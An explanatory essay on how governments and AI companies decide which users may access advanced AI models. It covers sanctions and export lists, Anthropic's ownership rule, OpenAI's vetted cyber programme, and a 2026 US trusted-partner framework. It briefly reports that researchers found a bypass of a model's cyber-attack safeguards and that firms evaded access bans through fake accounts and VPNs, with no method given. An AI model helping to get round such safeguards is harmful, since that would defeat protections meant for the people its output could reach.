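# Who decides which users an AI model may restrict, and how such lists become political

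## Lists of restricted users and what they do

Companies that run large artificial intelligence (AI) models, among them OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, refuse to serve people in certain countries, firms with certain owners and customers who break their terms. Some of these exclusions are the company's own choice, while others follow from a government's order or request. Many of those are based on lists that governments drew up to control exports, freeze money and fight terrorism, long before anyone sold access to an AI model.

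A designation is a decision by an official or a company to put a named person, firm or group on a list of restricted users. Delisting removes the name. A deny-list names those who may not have access, whereas an allow-list names the only ones who may. OpenAI uses an allow-list of countries. It publishes a list of the places where it supports its API (the interface through which other companies' software calls a model), but no list of the places where it doesn't. Anyone who uses the service from an unlisted place risks losing their account.

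The choice between a deny-list and an allow-list matters most for people nobody has considered. A deny-list leaves them with access until someone adds them to it, while an allow-list shuts them out until someone adds them, and nobody has to give a reason for leaving them out. Early access to the most capable models often works like an allow-list, with organisations chosen as trusted partners able to use a model before the public can, or while the public cannot.

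### Rules about identity and rules about conduct

Some restrictions depend on who the user is, as defined by nationality, location, ownership or group membership. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national". The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the London defence think tank RUSI. Because the restriction depended only on nationality, foreigners could not regain access by behaving well. Anthropic cut off all its customers to avoid the difficulties of complying.

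Other restrictions depend on what the user does. OpenAI forbids distillation, the use of one model's answers to train a rival model. In the same month, it suspended API access for users linked to the Chinese company Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, according to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*. OpenAI said that nationality alone should not decide access.

Most government lists combine rules about conduct with rules about identity. Officials usually judge conduct, or the risk of it, when they add a name, but the exporter or bank that later checks the list looks only for the name. This makes the list easy to enforce, but it also means that a mistake or political motive in the original decision affects every later refusal.

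### Six government lists

The lists that matter most here differ in whose behaviour they restrict. The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts exporters, who need a licence to export to the foreign parties on it. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually reviews applications with a presumption of denial. According to BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025), the list contains no US persons and does not forbid all dealings with those on it, although BIS treats any such dealing as a warning sign. A company can be listed without having broken export law. BIS began the list in 1997 out of concern about weapons of mass destruction, but the grounds for listing now include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests.

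The 1260H List, the Pentagon's annual list of "Chinese military companies" operating in the United States, mainly restricts the Pentagon's own buying. The law that created the list attached no immediate penalty, but Congress added penalties later. According to *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), the Pentagon has been barred since 30 June 2026 from signing contracts with a listed company or one that a listed company controls. Its contractors also need a waiver before they use a listed company's AI products in Pentagon work.

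The SDN (Specially Designated Nationals) List imposes much heavier restrictions. The US Treasury freezes the assets of the people and organisations on it, and Americans generally may not deal with them, according to *Specially Designated Nationals (SDN) Lists*, a page by OFAC, the Treasury office in charge.

Three further lists concern terrorism. The US Secretary of State may designate a foreign group as a Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO), which makes it a crime to knowingly give the group material support. Its foreign members may not enter the United States, and the Treasury may require banks to block its assets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Foreign Terrorist Organization (FTO) List* counted 81 groups in September 2025. *Combating Terrorism* (2015), a report from Congress's audit office, GAO, had counted 59. The freezes have often blocked few assets. GAO found that, as of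 2013, the Treasury had blocked about $22 million belonging to seven of the 59 groups.

British proscription, the power to ban an organisation as concerned in terrorism, restricts speech more. Under the rules in the UK government's *Proscribed terrorist groups or organisations*, it is a crime to belong to a banned organisation, to invite support for it, including moral support, or to express a supportive opinion while reckless about whether it will encourage others to support the organisation. Each offence carries up to 14 years in prison. The United Nations list covers people and groups tied to Islamic State and al-Qaida, who face an assets freeze, a travel ban and an arms embargo. The UN Security Council's *Security Council ISIL (Da'esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Amends 21 Entries* (2026) traces these measures to a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council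 bind member states.

### Why governments keep lists

A list can change in days, while a prosecution can take years. BIS can change its export rules without the usual American step of first publishing a draft for comment, as its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) notes. The British Home Secretary decided on 20 June 2025 to ban the protest group Palestine Action and planned to put a draft order before Parliament ten days later, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R Ammori v SSHD* (2026). A slower process would be no use against a company that is about to receive equipment for a missile programme.

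Lists also let a government act before harm occurs, whereas criminal law mostly applies after an offence. BIS's regulation lets officials list a party that they reasonably believe poses "a significant risk of being or becoming involved" in harmful activity, and the FTO statute covers groups that retain the capability and intent to commit terrorism. Anthropic reasons the same way about its customers. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that a company under Chinese control may have to share data or cooperate with intelligence services whatever its managers prefer, so Anthropic refuses such customers without waiting for misuse. This argument is serious because no one can take back what a hostile intelligence service has already learned from a model. But acting early also means restricting some parties that have done nothing wrong and never would have.

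Some listings rely on evidence that a government cannot publish. GAO reported that the State Department used information from intelligence agencies to support its designations of foreign terrorist organizations. Publishing an informant's account or an intercepted call would often destroy the source. The decision-maker and perhaps a judge see this closed evidence, but the listed party does not. This lets the government act on what it knows, but the listed party has to guess what to rebut.

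AI companies have similar reasons for sorting their users. RUSI criticizes how Washington has handled access, but accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts before they receive the most capable models and for controlling the setting in which they work. Its objection concerns accountability, including who sets the tiers, what published criteria they use, and what someone denied access can do about it.

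### What an AI company can do to a user

An AI provider can restrict someone in three ways. It can deny them an account or close the one they have, refuse a particular request, or give weaker help, for instance by passing the request to a less capable model.

Closing accounts suits rules about identity, because the provider objects to the customers themselves, whatever they ask the model. But restricted users can get around it. Anthropic told Congress that it believed Alibaba had created around 25,000 fake accounts and used them for more than 28.8 million interactions with its Claude model, according to The Next Web. The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem involves bans on both sides* reports that other Chinese companies have reached Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through cloud services, overseas subsidiaries and VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

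Refusing a request is narrower than closing an account and suits rules about conduct, since the user can still ask about other things. A provider can also base refusals on identity, answering a vetted security researcher but not a stranger who types the same words. Users know when their account is closed or their request is refused, and can complain, but they may not know they have been given weaker help unless the provider tells them.

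### One firm under several rules

A hypothetical start-up in Singapore builds warehouse robots and uses an AI model to write their control software. A company in Shenzhen, in mainland China, owns 55 percent of it. The start-up has broken no rule and has no military customers.

Suppose first that the Shenzhen parent is on no government list. Then none of the six lists applies to the start-up. OpenAI could accept it as a customer, since it serves some Chinese-owned firms in places where it can enforce its safeguards and has confirmed that it supplies Singapore subsidiaries of Chinese groups. Anthropic would refuse it, because its terms exclude any firm more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in a region it does not support, wherever the firm operates. Both American providers would be acting lawfully.

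If the start-up wanted its own advanced chips, where it is based might matter more than who owns it. New American rules require companies in Singapore and four other countries to apply for export licences for such chips, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* (2026).

If the Commerce Department put the parent on the Entity List, the start-up would still be free of the listing as of early December 2026. BIS says that the obligations do not "per se" extend to a legally separate subsidiary, although exporters should take extra care, and a subsidiary that bought goods on its parent's behalf would probably be breaking the law. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to foreign firms at least half owned by listed parties. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade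 deal with China, as Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) describes, and it has since extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. If the rule returns, American suppliers will need licences for goods they can now sell to the start-up freely, even though nothing about the start-up will have changed.

A place on the 1260H List would have nearly the reverse effect. The start-up could no longer sell robots to the Pentagon, assuming that a 55 percent stake gives the parent control, but it could still buy American AI. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent are all on the list, and OpenAI and Google both confirmed in 2026 that they supply those companies' Singapore subsidiaries, which The Next Web describes as entirely legal. Listing is a real possibility for a robotics group. In June 2026 the Pentagon added 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries, and Kobes and colleagues note that the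 additions included the Chinese robot maker Unitree.

Only the SDN List would require both OpenAI and Anthropic to turn the start-up away, whatever their own policies. According to the law firm Willkie, the list's restrictions extend to any company in which a listed party holds 50 percent or more, so Americans could generally have no dealings with the start-up.

### When a listing becomes political

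The start-up's changing fortunes are not in themselves a sign of abuse, because a rule about what the Pentagon buys and a rule about frozen assets have different purposes. Political targeting means restricting someone for their views, affiliations or bargaining value rather than for the conduct named in the list's own criterion. Those responsible seldom admit to it, so outsiders have to infer it, and three questions can help them.

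Readers can check a listing by comparing the stated reason with the list's criteria. When the Pentagon listed Alibaba and Baidu, it cited indirect affiliation with China's state-assets commission and contributions to "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of drawing civilian industry into defence work. The statute names both kinds of tie, so the reasons match the criteria, though they may not be true. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the list, calling the designation "arbitrary and capricious". The comparison is less useful when a criterion is broad. Almost any reason can match the Entity List's "foreign policy interests", so a designation can satisfy that wording while serving a purpose that has little to do with what the company did.

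A fair test of whether like cases are treated alike compares decisions by the same body. The fact that OpenAI accepts the Singapore start-up and Anthropic refuses it shows only that their policies differ. An explanation would be needed if Anthropic refused the start-up but served another Singapore firm with the same ownership, or if OpenAI suspended a Chinese customer for distillation but ignored the same conduct by an American one. Outsiders can seldom make this comparison well, because they see the names on a list but not the cases that officials considered and dropped.

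The Affiliates Rule does badly when tested on whether listings change because of events unrelated to the conduct. The rule was suspended after the trade deal, although the deal did not change the risk that a subsidiary would pass goods to a listed parent. A defender could correctly reply that export-control law openly serves foreign policy, and that a government may lawfully trade one foreign-policy interest against another. But accepting this means accepting that a firm like the start-up can gain or lose access for reasons it cannot influence.

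Timing alone cannot show whether a change to a list was political. According to Congressional Research Service tables, the United States designated the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, as a foreign terrorist organization on 19 January 2021, removed them on 16 February and designated them again in March 2025. A new president took office the day after the first designation, and four weeks is little time for an armed group to reform. A new administration may have a political motive for removing a group, but it may also honestly weigh the same evidence differently, or give more weight to the harm a designation does to civilians under the group's control. To distinguish these motives, an outsider needs the stated reasons and the treatment of comparable groups.

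## The rules AI companies set themselves

Anthropic refuses the Singapore start-up with the Shenzhen owner because of its own rule, not a law. It announced the rule on 5 September 2025. Anthropic already refused companies based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but some had kept using its Claude models through subsidiaries registered in other countries. It now also refuses their majority-owned subsidiaries, such as the start-up. Nicholas Cook, an AI lawyer with 15 years' experience at international law firms in China, says in TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) that no major US AI company had formally and publicly done this before.

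### Why Anthropic looks at owners

Anthropic warned that foreign subsidiaries could build products that "ultimately serve adversarial military and intelligence services", in a statement reported by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* reports that the company also cited the risk of forced data-sharing and warned that Chinese groups could train competing models on Claude's answers.

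Anthropic looks at ownership because it fears military use and forced data-sharing. A provider can find out who owns a subsidiary, but it can't see what the subsidiary passes to its parent. Copying is a weaker reason for an ownership rule, because a provider can look for copying in an account's behavior and close the account, as OpenAI did with users linked to Alibaba. Detection can come late, though. The fake accounts Anthropic attributed to Alibaba had exchanged millions of messages with Claude by the time Anthropic told Congress about them. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models.

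An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", and conceded that competitors would pick up some of the business. Cook thought the immediate effect might be modest, since many Chinese groups already preferred local models. Anthropic, then valued at $183 billion, could afford the loss, but turning away paying customers is still some evidence that it believed its reasons for the rule. It is less clear whether the rule holds China back. The Decoder expected little effect in China until American training runs far outgrow what Chinese firms can manage on domestic chips, because those firms have strong models of their own.

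Anthropic openly gave a political reason for its policy of not selling to majority Chinese-owned groups. An executive said the policy fitted a commitment to "democratic interests in US leadership in AI", according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups*. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly argued for technological sanctions on China. Choosing ownership as the criterion was a political judgement, but Anthropic follows its own published rule when it refuses a Chinese-owned firm, and customers can read that rule in advance.

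Anthropic's current rule is wider than the one it announced in 2025. It excludes people in an unsupported region, companies registered there and those companies' employees anywhere in the world, according to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026). It also excludes companies elsewhere if people or organisations from unsupported regions own a majority stake in them or otherwise control them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic called its November 2026 update a clarification of existing policy. Meduza compared the list of supported countries with the version from May and found no change. Anthropic's *Commercial terms* make the policy part of the customer's contract, so an excluded firm that uses Claude anyway breaches that contract even if it breaks no law.

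### What the law requires and what companies add

American providers are subject to the same sanctions law but support different countries. The Russian state news agency Sputnik, in *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), named 11 countries missing from Anthropic's list. OpenAI also leaves out eight of them, including China, Russia and Iran, but supports its API in the other three, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen. Excluding those three looks like Anthropic's own decision, because if American law required it, OpenAI would be breaking the law.

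The law requires some exclusions. Every American provider must refuse people and firms on the SDN List, and the United States maintains broad embargoes on a few countries, including Cuba, Iran and North Korea. OpenAI's terms pass this duty on to customers. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* reproduces the clause, which forbids anyone to use the company's services in, or for the benefit of, a country under a US embargo.

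The Next Web explains that American law has no blanket ban on supplying AI software to Chinese companies, even those on the 1260H List. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore go beyond what sanctions law requires when they leave China off their lists of supported countries. Anthropic goes further by also refusing Chinese-owned firms in other countries.

OpenAI's restrictions mostly follow the user's location. People who opened an account in a supported country may have trouble logging in while traveling in an unsupported one, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. Anthropic also considers the user's employer. An engineer who lives in Berlin and works for a Moscow software firm is not allowed to use Claude, although OpenAI's country list would not exclude her.

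Google offers its AI services in Hong Kong, which is not on OpenAI's list of supported countries and territories. Google's terms forbid distillation, but the company accepts that geographical limits alone can't prevent it, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

Chinese developers often publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run a model. This gives up most of the control that American providers keep. DeepSeek, for example, released its R1 model in January 2025 under the MIT licence, a standard open-source licence that does not restrict who may use the model. People who have downloaded R1 can run it on their own computers without an account that DeepSeek could close. DeepSeek can still choose whom to serve through its own website and API.

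American providers also try to stop excluded customers from gaining access through intermediaries. Anthropic's ownership rule covers firms that reach Claude through a cloud service. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required approval for outside platforms that connect users directly to its models, according to EconoTimes. These platforms, including small companies that resell access, must meet OpenAI's safeguards and investigate suspected violations by their own customers.

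Companies sometimes use government lists for purposes the government never intended. OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* requires subcontractors to screen the staff they assign to OpenAI's work against sanctions and export-control lists, which is ordinary compliance. But it also bars them from sourcing staff from countries with the State Department's highest travel warning. The State Department writes those warnings to tell Americans where travel is dangerous, and they don't show whether the people who live there can be trusted.

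### How to count ownership

A rule based on percentage of ownership has to specify whether exactly half is enough, whether to add several owners' shares together, and how to treat a chain of companies. Small differences in wording can change whether a company is covered.

Suppose two companies on the list own 30 and 20 percent of a firm. A rule that adds their holdings together covers the firm if the threshold is "at least 50 percent", but not if it is "more than 50 percent". A rule that counts each owner separately doesn't cover the firm under either wording.

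Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of a robot maker. If the stakes are multiplied, the listed company's economic share of the robot maker is 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6), so the rule doesn't cover the robot maker. If the rule is instead applied one company at a time, it covers the holding company because the listed company owns a majority of it. The holding company's whole 60 percent stake then counts, so the rule covers the robot maker too.

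The stepwise method comes closer to measuring control than multiplying the stakes does, since multiplication measures the owner's share of the profits. A company at the top of a chain of three 51 percent holdings is entitled to only about 13 percent of the last firm's profits, but it can usually choose the directors at every level.

The stepwise method can also miss a company whose profits belong mostly to a listed owner. Suppose the listed company owns 40 percent of the robot maker directly, and 40 percent of a holding company that owns the other 60 percent. Multiplication gives the listed company 40 + 24 = 64 percent of the robot maker. Under the stepwise method, the holding company falls below the threshold, so its stake is not counted. Only the direct 40 percent counts, and the robot maker is not covered.

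The Treasury's 2014 guidance uses a threshold of 50 percent or more for the SDN List, adds listed owners' stakes together and follows ownership chains step by step. The Commerce Department's Affiliates Rule, now suspended, took the same approach. The Pentagon's ban on contracts depends on whether a listed company controls the supplier. Anthropic's 2025 announcement set a threshold of more than 50 percent and included indirect ownership, but gave no method for adding stakes together or following a chain.

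| Rule | Threshold | Two listed owners with 30% and 20% | A 60% stake in a firm that owns 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDN List | 50% or more | Covered | Covered |
| Affiliates Rule (suspended) | 50% or more | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | More than 50% | Not covered | Covered only if counted step by step |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Majority stake or control | Covered only if the owners have control | Covered if the top owner controls both firms |

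For the Anthropic rows, "listed" means based in an unsupported region.

These details could decide what happens to the Singapore start-up. If its Shenzhen owner cut its stake from 55 to exactly 50 percent, the start-up would no longer meet Anthropic's 2025 threshold, but it would still meet the Treasury's if the owner were on the SDN List. Anthropic also added control as a criterion, which makes the restriction harder to avoid by selling a few shares to a friendly investor. But control is harder to prove than a percentage, so Anthropic has more room for judgement and the start-up is less certain of the result.

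### Passports and identity checks

Anthropic's policy on supported regions doesn't mention nationality or citizenship. Yet in October 2026, people living outside Russia complained that Anthropic had closed their Claude accounts immediately after they uploaded a Russian passport, according to Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026). One was a Russian citizen living in New Zealand, a supported country, on a four-year visa. He said Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before closing his account and didn't explain the closure. Anthropic told a user in Georgia that its systems had found many "signals" of policy violations and that its staff had confirmed them, but it didn't tell him what he had done wrong.

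The evidence that Anthropic was excluding people by nationality is suggestive but weak. It consists of posts on Reddit, X and Telegram, where people whose checks went smoothly have little reason to write. Some of those who lost access may also have used a VPN or broken another rule. Chinese users reported mixed results, which a simple ban on Chinese passports would not produce. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that one user said Anthropic approved him on 31 October and closed his account after a second check on 12 November, while others kept their access after showing a Chinese passport.

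Anthropic began identity checks in April, and access from an unsupported region or unauthorised resale can trigger a check. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably to comply with the American order of June 2026 against foreign users. The government lifted that order on 30 June, and nothing public connects it to the later account closures. Still, a company that collects nationality data can use it to exclude people in ways that its published rules don't mention. Anthropic could do much to settle whether this happens if it published how many people it checks and how many accounts it then closes, by nationality and country of residence. As of 12 November it had published no totals.

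### Trusted access to models that find security flaws

Companies have switched from deny-lists to allow-lists for models that are very good at finding security flaws. The same skill helps a defender repair a system and an attacker break into it, so providers can't easily tell good requests from bad ones by reading them, and instead try to find out who is asking.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release and initially let only a few dozen trusted cybersecurity vendors, large technology companies and the US government test it under Project Glasswing, according to HSF Kramer. This limited the danger while the partners looked for flaws in their own systems. But a security firm that Anthropic never approached was not refused access, so it has no decision to challenge.

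Users can apply to join OpenAI's cyber programme, now called Daybreak. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added more tiers, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which makes some ordinary models refuse fewer requests for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red, normally open only to organisations, adds specialised cyber models and supports penetration testing, in which experts break into a system with its owner's permission. One of those models, GPT-6 Cyber, needs separate approval.

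Individual applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and register a physical security key. They also go through an identity check that includes government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* explains that the identity company Persona may verify an organisation before OpenAI checks its eligibility and suitability. Persona also handles the passport checks for Claude, which is made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

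Passing these checks doesn't guarantee access, and neither does a commercial contract. OpenAI also considers the risk, the intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". The last criterion makes sense if OpenAI wants the models to protect as many people as possible, but it could favour a large security vendor over an equally honest researcher who works alone. OpenAI invites nonprofits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure to seek subsidised access, though its *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that expressing interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model.

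OpenAI decides who gets access and explains only some of its refusals. When users lose access because their security settings no longer qualify, OpenAI tells them which requirement they failed. When someone fails verification and remains ineligible, OpenAI says its support staff can neither override the decision nor give details of the checks behind it. This secrecy is defensible because a detailed explanation would help an impostor do better next time, but it also prevents an honest applicant from correcting a mistake.

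After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the Daybreak Blue users affected by the fault. It apologised and told these users, who had done nothing wrong, to reapply under its current requirements, with no promise of approval.

### Whether providers may choose their customers

The case for letting AI companies make these choices starts with the freedom of any business to choose its customers. A provider that thinks a customer will misuse its model shouldn't have to wait for a government to agree. Competition also limits the harm from a bad decision. OpenAI will serve some Chinese-owned firms that Anthropic refuses, and a firm that both refuse can download a Chinese model. A government ban removes that choice because it binds every supplier.

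Critics can reply that a handful of companies now control a tool that people use for almost everything. Many countries require railways and telephone companies to serve everyone on similar terms because their customers have no alternative. Businesses already depend on particular AI models. When Anthropic's strongest models became unavailable in June 2026, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued the US government and said the loss had significantly affected its business, according to HSF Kramer. The government caused that interruption, but a customer cut off by a provider has the same problem.

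Cooperation between providers could also weaken the protection that competition gives customers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies have begun sharing information about suspected distillation. This helps them catch a copier who moves from one company to the next. But if one company wrongly flagged a customer and the others relied on its warning, the customer could lose access to all three. There is no evidence so far of a shared blacklist.

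The disagreement depends largely on whether the excluded customer has a good alternative. Customers have several for everyday programming, so Anthropic's freedom to refuse a Chinese-owned robot maker does limited damage. The strongest cyber models have few substitutes, and a security firm without access may have to compete against firms that have it. Providers have the best safety reasons for choosing the users of these models carefully, but a wrongly refused applicant also has the most to lose and the strongest claim to an explanation.

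## How Washington came to choose who gets the strongest models

Until June 2026, AI companies chose the users of their strongest cyber models themselves. Anthropic picked the first testers of Mythos, and OpenAI vetted applicants to its cyber programme. In June the US government began taking part in these decisions, and it was still doing so in early December. It has not published the names of the organisations it has cleared or the criteria it uses.

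### The order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 2 June. It concerns "covered frontier models", AI models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, uses a classified test to decide which models qualify.

Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework for developers. A participating developer can ask whether its new model is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose which partners get early access.

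Early access has a sensible purpose. A bank that gets such a model two weeks before the public can fix flaws in its systems before criminals start looking for them.

The order doesn't define a trusted partner. It states only the purpose of early access, which is to "promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". A separate passage calls for the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools, but it doesn't describe them as trusted partners. A hospital could not learn from the order whether it qualified or where to apply. If officials turned it down, it could not sue under the order, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

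Since 2024 a Commerce Department office, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had tested unreleased models under public agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026 (Tillipman, 2026, *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer*). The agreements gave the office no say in who a company's early customers were. A week after Trump signed the order, officials reportedly told the office to stop publishing its assessments while agencies implemented the order.

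The technology industry had already won a concession. The White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May, reportedly after phone calls from technology leaders. The version Trump signed 12 days later cut the government's early access from 90 days to 30. OpenAI and Anthropic both praised the signed version.

### The letter of 12 June

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which tells a single company that certain exports now need a licence. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and the department had earlier used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), this one required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The term "foreign person" covers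 companies incorporated outside the United States and people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents.

Because Anthropic had no licence, the licence requirement had the effect of a ban that evening, though it was not formally one. Anthropic could not separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the American users the letter did not restrict.

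The letter came after a US company, reportedly Amazon, warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable from helping with cyberattacks. Amazon both invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. He compared what the bypass made available to a working cyber weapon.

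Anthropic disputed most of this in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It said testers, including the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours on Fable without finding a way to defeat its safeguards broadly. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses, so withdrawing models for having one would stop nearly all new releases.

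Outsiders can't settle which account is right, because they haven't seen the research that prompted the warning. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down. But it had itself judged Mythos too dangerous for general release two months earlier, so the government was not inventing the danger. The government's case is harder to reconcile with Rozenshtein's report that officials had no plans to put similar controls on other companies' models with comparable cyber abilities.

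### From a ban on foreigners to a list of partners

On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent a second letter. According to Mayer Brown, it exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It offered no exemption for Fable 5. Anthropic announced that the government had approved Mythos for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure.

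The second letter turned a rule about nationality into an allow-list. A foreign engineer at an approved power company could now use Mythos, but an American at an unapproved company could not, even though neither letter restricted Americans. This happened because Anthropic had difficulty checking nationality, but officials now held the list.

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on the same day, but only to a small group. It said it had shown the models to the government beforehand and was limiting the launch at the government's request. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned a launch open to everyone. OpenAI also objected to making this sort of government control over access the "long-term default", according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026).

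Accounts differ on how much the government decided in OpenAI's case. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared its partners' participation with the government, which could mean that OpenAI chose the partners and passed on their names. RANE says the government vetted the partners, and PYMNTS says the administration approved them.

Two weeks after the first letter, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back a powerful model, which weakens the complaint that the government had singled out Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order that took a model away from existing customers. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had first refused a request, that refusal would explain the difference without any bias against the company.

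The government lifted the Anthropic order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored the models the next day. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the confusion on a failure to prepare, telling Politico that the government had hired none of the experts it needed and had ended up with an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" for approvals, PYMNTS reports.

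### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework at the end of July and decided not to publish it. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it expressly leaves open models alone once their developers have released them. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces".

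Large developers have read the rules of the government's AI review framework, while open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview, as Stan (2026) found in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A large company can therefore prepare a release with the review in mind, but a small one has to guess whether the government will consider its model covered and what to do if it does.

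Customers were also confused about how officials awarded trusted-partner status. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described the status as perhaps one of the most sought-after in corporate America. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the White House to publish the framework and warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government.

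On 7 August, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, asked for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents. It sued on 1 September. The group wanted the framework itself, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority for the arrangement (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

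On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, withheld all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that the office had to supply. One record is the seven-page pre-release review framework, dated 31 July. Another is a draft executive order, which the government identifies as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 records, which are emails to AI companies and one letter from the Commerce Department, identify the trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release.

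The index gives the best public evidence of how the selection works. Officials explained that the names come from confidential customer lists that the AI companies submitted. So a company seems to submit a list of customers and then learn which ones the government has cleared. If this is the only route, a hospital that wants early access needs an AI company to list it and then officials to clear it. Either the company or the government could leave the hospital out without telling it.

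The practice outlasted the June emergency. The 28 records date from 25 June, the day before the second Anthropic letter and the GPT-5.6 preview, to 17 September, more than six weeks after the administration finished the framework.

The government gave several grounds for keeping the records secret, including that their release could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the partner list contains confidential business information. Both claims are plausible for the partners' names. A hostile intelligence service could use a public list to find organisations that hold a powerful model and are worth breaking into, and AI companies don't normally publish their customer lists.

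These reasons don't explain why the government should also hide the rules. "There is no good reason to hide how the program works," Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, told The Daily Signal in *SCOOP*, although he accepted that officials might need to classify the test. Tillipman similarly argues that developers could train a model to do well on a published test, but could not cheat just by knowing what makes a model covered or how to challenge a decision. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified and publishing a simpler threshold, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

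### Whether using a model is an export

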